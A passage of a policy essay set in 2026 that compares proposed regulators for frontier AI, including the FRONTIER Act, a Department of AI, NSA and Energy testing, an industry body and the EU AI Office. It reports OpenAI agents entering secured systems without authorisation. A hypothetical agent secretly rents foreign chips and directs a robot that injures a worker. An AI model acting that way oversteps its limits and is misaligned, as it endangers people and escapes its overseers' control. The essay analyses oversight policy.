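Plan A needs about ten years, so it is especially sensitive to algorithmic progress. If algorithms improve threefold each year, then after ten years each chip that a cheating government had hidden at the start could do training work that originally required about 59,000 chips. The AI Futures Project's estimate that a covert project would need more than a decade is hard to believe unless progress slows greatly.

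In AI 2040, the two governments try to slow algorithmic progress by steering companies towards improving their models through larger training runs, which inspectors can measure, rather than through new algorithms. Companies also have to publish their research, so none can profit for long from a secret discovery. The AI Futures Project therefore expects them to spend less on looking for one.

Critics doubt that this incentive matters that much. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and companies across the industry built on it. The critics fear that someone experimenting with small models will discover a far more efficient method, and that Plan A's rules will then require the discoverer to publish it. They would rather restrict the sharing of such research, as MIRI's treaty does. Others would leave research unrestricted and cut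 the supply of chips much more sharply than Plan A does, hoping that research will slow without chips to test ideas on.

Some evidence supports that hope. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that two innovations, the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, could account for most of the efficiency gained between 2017 and 2023. Both help more at larger scales. In the paper's experiments, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If this pattern is general, a cap on compute also limits efficiency gains, and a hidden laboratory with few chips gains much less than the headline rates of progress suggest.

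But the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, and the paper extrapolated from there to 10^23. The Epoch AI essay adds that models kept improving over a recent year without much growth in training compute, and its author thinks better data is probably the reason. If so, Plan A's regulators would have to control data as well as algorithms and chips. A company might publish training examples meant to make its chatbot more pleasant to use, and nobody would know whether the examples also made models more capable until another company had trained on them.

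## Which body should set the rules

If a compute limit has to fall as algorithms improve, someone needs the legal power to lower it. In the United States, no one has that power over advanced AI models in general. BIS controls chip exports, state vehicle departments license driverless cars, and the AI Kill Switch Act would let Homeland Security order shutdowns. Several members of Congress want to give one federal body a wider role, but they disagree about which. Some leading AI companies would prefer an industry regulator modelled on FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers. The European Union has already given the job to its AI Office, part of the European Commission.

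| Arrangement | Who writes the rules? | Who inspects? | What can it stop? | Who can overrule it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of AI (Sanders and Casar) | The department | The department | Development and release | The president and the courts |
| Commerce Department (FRONTIER Act) | An under secretary | Private assessors with a federal licence | Development or use that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | A federal court in Washington |
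| Energy Department (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Congress and the department | The department | Release by a developer that refuses testing | Congress and the courts |
| National Security Agency (Warner) | A board based at NIST | The agency | Nothing | Developers may ignore its advice |
| Industry body, if it copied FINRA | The body, with government approval | Its own examiners | A member's business | A government agency and the courts |
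| EU AI Office | EU legislators and the Commission | The office | Sale of a model in the EU | The EU's Court of Justice |
| White House accord | Each company | An outside auditor | Nothing | Nobody |

### A Department of Artificial Intelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the most far-reaching of the bills in September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). After the pause, developers would need federal approval to deploy an advanced system. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty", according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial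 Superintelligence Act*. Scientists would advise the department, which would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence.

Requiring approval puts the burden of proof on the developer. If officials cannot tell whether a model is safe, it stays unreleased, whereas under most of the other proposals it would go on sale. Approval would also delay safe models, and the department would have to hire its experts from the same small group of researchers that AI companies employ.

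The pause would also give companies a reason to want the department's rules quickly, while people who hoped for a long pause would gain from delays and lawsuits. Congress could set a deadline for the rules, but it would then have to decide whether missing it would end the pause.

Officials would need to know which systems to pause. If the pause applied only above 10^25 operations, it would miss efficient models such as Kimi K2.5, as the EU's threshold does.

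The definition of superintelligence could cause more trouble. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, would include any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. Crowell & Moring list further criteria, including the ability to enter secured computer systems without authorisation. OpenAI's agents did that in July, and some ran on a model that already had paying customers. If meeting one criterion were enough, the department might have to begin by banning products already on the market.

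A cabinet department also answers to the president. If Congress created the department during President Trump's term, he would nominate its first secretary. WLRN reported that in September he called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed has proposed an independent AI safety agency instead. That would help only if the president could not dismiss its head for disagreeing with him.

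### Private assessors with a federal licence

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would add an under secretary for AI security to the existing Department of Commerce. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed the bill. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the under secretary, who would have to set minimum requirements for large developers' safety plans within 180 days.

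Private firms, rather than government staff, would do most of the inspecting. A developer that had earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over the previous three years would have to hire an "independent verification organization", a private firm licensed by the under secretary. The firm could see unredacted records, question staff and examine systems, including models the developer used only internally. At least every six months, it would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes first. Somewhat smaller developers would need only a yearly audit of whether they followed their own safety plans.

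The assessors would judge whether a developer had reduced a model's catastrophic risk enough that the expected benefits outweighed it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model would bring $500 billion in benefits but might cause an accident costing $10 trillion. An assessor who put the chance of an accident at 1 per cent would expect a loss of $100 billion and pass the model, while one who put it at 10 per cent would expect a loss of $1 trillion and fail it. No existing test can reliably distinguish between those two probabilities, so the result could depend on which firm the developer hired.

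Developers would prefer a lenient assessor. Few developers would be large enough to need one, so an assessor that lost a client might lose much of its income. The bill tries to prevent leniency by requiring assessors to prove their independence and disclose their funding. An assessor would also lose its licence if models it had verified proved unsafe, unless it had warned the developer and recommended an adequate repair. But it would be immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which removes another reason to be careful. A simple improvement would be for the under secretary to choose the assessor and charge the developer for its work.

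The Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the under secretary could raise that threshold but not lower it. If algorithms keep improving, the under secretary should have the opposite power. If the computation needed for a given ability falls sixfold each year, then two years later a developer could match a model at the threshold with 2.8 × 10^24 operations and have no duties under the Act. Congress would have to pass a new law to cover that developer.

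### Forty-five days without a court

The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use. The secretary would need to find an imminent risk of a single incident that killed or seriously injured more than 50 people, or destroyed more than $1 billion of property. That threshold is much higher than those in the AI Kill Switch Act, and the July breach probably would not have met it. But developers would have to report any "loss of control" of a frontier model within 72 hours, so OpenAI might have had to report what its staff saw in May.

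In an emergency, the secretary could issue a provisional order before completing the formal finding. It would last up to 45 days, and no court could review it during that time unless the company claimed that the law itself was unconstitutional. The company could get a hearing inside the department, where the secretary would have to justify the order. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after a new finding.

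Forty-five days is a long time for a company to wait for a judge, but the automatic expiry is an advantage over the AI Kill Switch Act, whose orders have no end date. An order would also cover later models that the developer trained substantially on the suspended model's outputs, so the developer could not avoid it by distilling the model into a new one. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and a person who deliberately broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

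One clause of the FRONTIER Act would make that Act the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A president could not use an older emergency law to punish a disfavoured company on that ground, and the company could sue if one tried. If Congress also passed the AI Kill Switch Act and changed neither bill, Homeland Security could not use its shutdown power against the most dangerous models, because the AI Kill Switch Act does not expressly refer to the FRONTIER Act. Congress would have to add a reference or choose between the two departments.

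### Tests by the Energy Department or the NSA

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in 2025 that the Department of Energy test models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The department would have 90 days to start the testing programme, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. A developer that released a model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day, according to the text on Congress.wiki. A later proposal from the Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn would put a similar programme in the same department, partly to study how AI systems might escape human control.

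The Energy Department is a plausible choice because it already employs scientists who can test dangerous technology and keep the results secret. Its laboratories design nuclear weapons and run some of the world's fastest supercomputers. But it has little experience regulating software companies. The bill's main purpose is to give Congress evidence for later laws, and according to Congress Docket, Congress would have to approve any change to the definition of the systems covered. The ban on release depends on whether a developer cooperates, so a developer that took part and did badly could apparently still sell its model.

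Senator Mark Warner's bill, S. 5061, would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) a working copy of a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government systems. A June executive order already invites developers to share models for up to 30 days, but they may decline.

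Warner's bill covers any model that performs well on tasks posing a serious risk to national security or public safety, instead of setting a FLOP threshold. A board based at NIST would choose the tests. This avoids outdated compute limits and would cover a dangerous model even if it was cheap to train. But a developer would have to test its model to find out whether the law applied, and the board could change the tests while the model was in development.

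The NSA could advise a developer but could not delay a release. The penalty for withholding a model would start at $100,000 a day, about 0.07 per cent of daily revenue for a company earning $50 billion a year. The Attorney General would have to give the company seven days to comply before enforcing the rule. A company might therefore release its model first, hand over a copy when the notice came, and avoid the penalty.

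The NSA is a poor choice for informing the public, though few organisations know more about breaking into computers. It would probably classify much of what it learned, and King & Spalding note that the bill does not explain how companies would take part in a classified review. The NSA also uses software flaws for spying. If a new model found a serious flaw in a common web browser, the agency could tell the browser's maker or keep the flaw for its own use. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *A Framework for America’s AI Future* (2026) calls for a review of how the government makes that choice when AI is involved. A collection of every leading model's weights would also attract foreign spies.

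Some members of the House want a more modest testing body in the Commerce Department. The version of H.R. 9363 before the House Science Committee (2026) would establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation there within 60 days. The committee approved the bill 29 to 0. Nobody in either party seems to object to more government research on AI security, but they disagree about giving the government power to stop companies.

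### Regulation by the industry

Stockbrokers in the United States generally have to join FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, to do business with the public. Members fund FINRA, which writes rules, examines their records, and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, must approve most of FINRA's rules and can reverse its penalties. Leading AI companies have proposed a similar body for frontier AI, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has discussed the idea with the industry, according to King & Spalding.

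An industry body could pay salaries that attract experts, and companies might share technical secrets with it more readily than with the NSA. But FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so no single firm provides much of its budget. An AI equivalent might have ten members, and if two of the largest threatened to leave, it could lose much of its budget and its knowledge of the newest models. Congress could prevent that by making membership compulsory. Congress would also need to give a government agency the SEC's role, or the companies would have the final say on their own rules.

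A private regulator would have difficulty acting in emergencies. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC could review the decision. The court thought it was probably unconstitutional to give a private body so much unsupervised power. A private AI regulator that ordered a developer to shut down a model immediately would face the same objection, so a government official would probably have to approve the order first.

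The White House has arranged a looser form of self-regulation. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, signed a voluntary accord on superintelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

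The accord took effect without a vote in Congress, and it could make directors consider risks they had left to engineers. An auditor might have noticed that OpenAI was not monitoring its July tests. But nobody can fine a company that ignores its auditor, and the company can leave the accord whenever compliance becomes expensive. The accord is therefore weakest when developers are competing closely, which is also when an outside check would be most useful.

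### The EU's AI Office

The AI Office has had more legal power than any of these American bodies since 2 August 2026, when the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect. Under the EU AI Act, it can demand a developer's documents, appoint independent experts, and test a model through the developer's online service or its source code. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU.

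Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with an annual turnover of $50 billion could owe $1.5 billion. At the FRONTIER Act's ordinary rate of $1 million a day, a single violation would have to last more than four years to incur the same fine.

The EU's legislators wrote the developers' main duties into the Act. Independent experts, with comments from the industry, then drafted a code of practice that developers can follow to show that they comply. The Commission can raise or lower the 10^25 threshold unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. That makes the EU's rules easier to update than the FRONTIER Act, though the Commission still has to notice that a threshold is out of date.

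The office's power depends on developers wanting European customers. The office can bar a model from the EU market but cannot stop a company from training or using it in California. OpenAI never planned to release the main research model behind the July breach, so it was probably outside the office's authority. Developers whose models were on sale before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply.

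The Commission also has conflicting aims, because it wants both safe products and a strong European AI industry. A secret American test at least gives European competitors no advantage. Companies can challenge the Commission in the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel or reduce a fine, but cases there often take years.

### An agent in Malaysia and a robot in Ohio

Suppose an American warehouse company uses an agent built on a leading US developer's model. The agent decides the company's computers are too slow and, without permission, uses the company's account to rent 200 H100s in Malaysia. Running on those chips, it directs a robot in Ohio, which crushes a worker's hand. BIS would have had no reason to stop the rental, because the customer is American and the chips were already in Malaysia.

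If the agent sent every decision to the developer's data centre, the developer could cut it off within seconds. If the agent had installed an open-weight model on the rented servers, the original developer could not stop it, and somebody would have to persuade the operator of the Malaysian data centre to turn the servers off. In either case, the warehouse company could switch off the robot, and federal workplace inspectors could investigate the injury.

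A Department of AI would have the clearest authority over the first version. It would already have approved the model and be monitoring it, so it could presumably withdraw the approval. In the second version, the department could question the warehouse company but would need Malaysia's help with the servers.

The FRONTIER Act might require the developer to report the incident within 72 hours as a loss of control. The Secretary of Commerce could not suspend the model over one injured worker without evidence that the same fault could soon cause a catastrophe. Homeland Security would have a better case under the AI Kill Switch Act, because the agent had pursued a goal that nobody intended. The department's order would bind the model's developer but not the Malaysian data centre.

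The Energy Department would have tested the model before release and might have seen similar behaviour. Its programme would help find the cause afterwards, but Hawley and Blumenthal did not design it to respond to emergencies. The NSA would have its own copy of a covered American model to study, and its foreign intelligence work might help it trace the agent in Malaysia. American law restricts what the NSA may do inside the United States, so another agency would have to handle the robot.

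An industry body could discipline the developer if the developer was a member. It would have no power over the warehouse company or the Malaysian data centre, and probably none over a foreign company that published an open-weight model. The EU's AI Office could demand the developer's records if the model was also on sale in Europe, but it could not stop anything in Malaysia or Ohio. Under the White House accord, the developer's board committee would presumably discuss the incident at its next meeting.

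Creating one powerful regulator would not remove the need for several others, because workplace inspectors already know about machines that injure people and a new AI department would take years to learn the same things. A regulator could do more by making sure incident reports reach every relevant agency on the same day. Otherwise, a workplace inspector might blame an injury on a faulty robot while another official investigated an unexplained cloud bill, without either learning that the two might be connected.

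Speed matters most for the copy abroad, which could move to another country while officials argued over whose case it was. No government will act as fast as a company that can halt its own models in 35 seconds. Public bodies are better suited to deciding in advance what companies must monitor and who must answer the phone at night.

### What states could still do

The original FRONTIER Act would prevent states from imposing new duties on AI developers to disclose information about catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. Overriding state law in this way is called preemption. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists recent safety laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. States could still regulate how people and businesses use AI, protect children, decide what their own agencies buy, and enforce general laws against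 fraud or injury.

Driverless car permits and limits on data centres would probably survive, because they mostly concern road safety and land use. A state law requiring developers to report a loss of control within 24 hours probably would not, even though the federal deadline is 72 hours.

Developers have a reasonable complaint about conflicting state rules. If 20 states each wanted a different report within a different number of hours, engineers would have to spend time on paperwork that they should spend fixing the fault. But preemption also makes one official's mistakes national. If the under secretary wrote weak rules, no state could correct them, and a company that wanted weak rules would have to influence only one office. When Cruise misled California's vehicle department, the department learned the truth from another agency. An AI regulator with no state counterparts would have fewer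 chances to discover a deception this way.

A 2025 House bill would have gone further by temporarily blocking certain state laws that restrict AI models. It has not advanced since the House referred it to committees, according to Congress Docket's *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (2025). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is now reworking the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. The 24-hour rule would then remain in force. Requirements would still differ between states, but developers could often meet them all by following the strictest.

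### An international agency

An international agency could have sent inspectors to the Malaysian data centre if Malaysia had agreed to inspections. The technical body in MIRI's proposed treaty could inspect large groups of chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the usual model for such proposals, can inspect but has no power to punish violations. It can report them to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto sanctions. An AI agency built the same way could expose American or Chinese misconduct, but either country could veto sanctions for its own violations.

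A body that needed the consent of 100 governments would be slow to change its rules, and a new threshold might be years out of date by the time they agreed to it. A small group of countries could move faster, but countries outside it would resent rules they had no part in writing, and AI agents could run in those countries.

A much narrower agreement would be enough for an incident like the one in Ohio. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime already requires its members to keep a contact point open at all hours for urgent requests about electronic evidence. A similar network for AI could let an American official ask a Malaysian one to preserve the records and suspend the rented servers within an hour. It would not need inspectors or a worldwide register of chips. It would fail against a government that had itself sent the agent, and no simpler measure could replace something like MIRI's treaty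 in that case.

### After the November elections

Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. They will take control of both chambers in January 2027, when all pending bills lapse and their sponsors have to reintroduce them. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome delaying tactics in the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republicans if they all voted together. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which would require 11 Republican senators and, with every member voting, up to 31 House Republicans.

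Those numbers make a Department of AI very unlikely before the 2028 presidential election. Trump opposes much milder rules, and many Democrats have not supported the ban on superintelligence. The bill could still affect the negotiations by making licensed assessors look like a compromise.

A version of the FRONTIER Act has better prospects. By mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring. Trahan's revision would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones with little human involvement. But Obernolte has not accepted her changes, and she may go ahead without him. A bill that did not preempt state law would please the states but lose some of the Republicans she needs to override a veto, so whether there is a federal regulator may depend on the dispute over state law.

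Democrats also disagree about who in Congress should write the law. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming chairs of existing committees are lobbying against one. Their interests will influence the choice of regulator, because a committee usually wants the power to go to the department it oversees. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and assess the causes of AI incidents.

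Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz were revising an older safety bill in September. Drafts would make companies legally responsible for reducing the harm their models cause, according to WLRN. Such a law could rely more on lawsuits than on a new agency. That might appeal to Republicans who dislike regulators, but courts usually act only after someone has suffered harm.

States may well act first. Democrats gained full control of the governments of six more states in November, and many of their candidates had promised action on data centres or digital surveillance. Each new state law gives developers another reason to want a single federal standard, which strengthens the bargaining position of members of Congress who want that standard to be strict.
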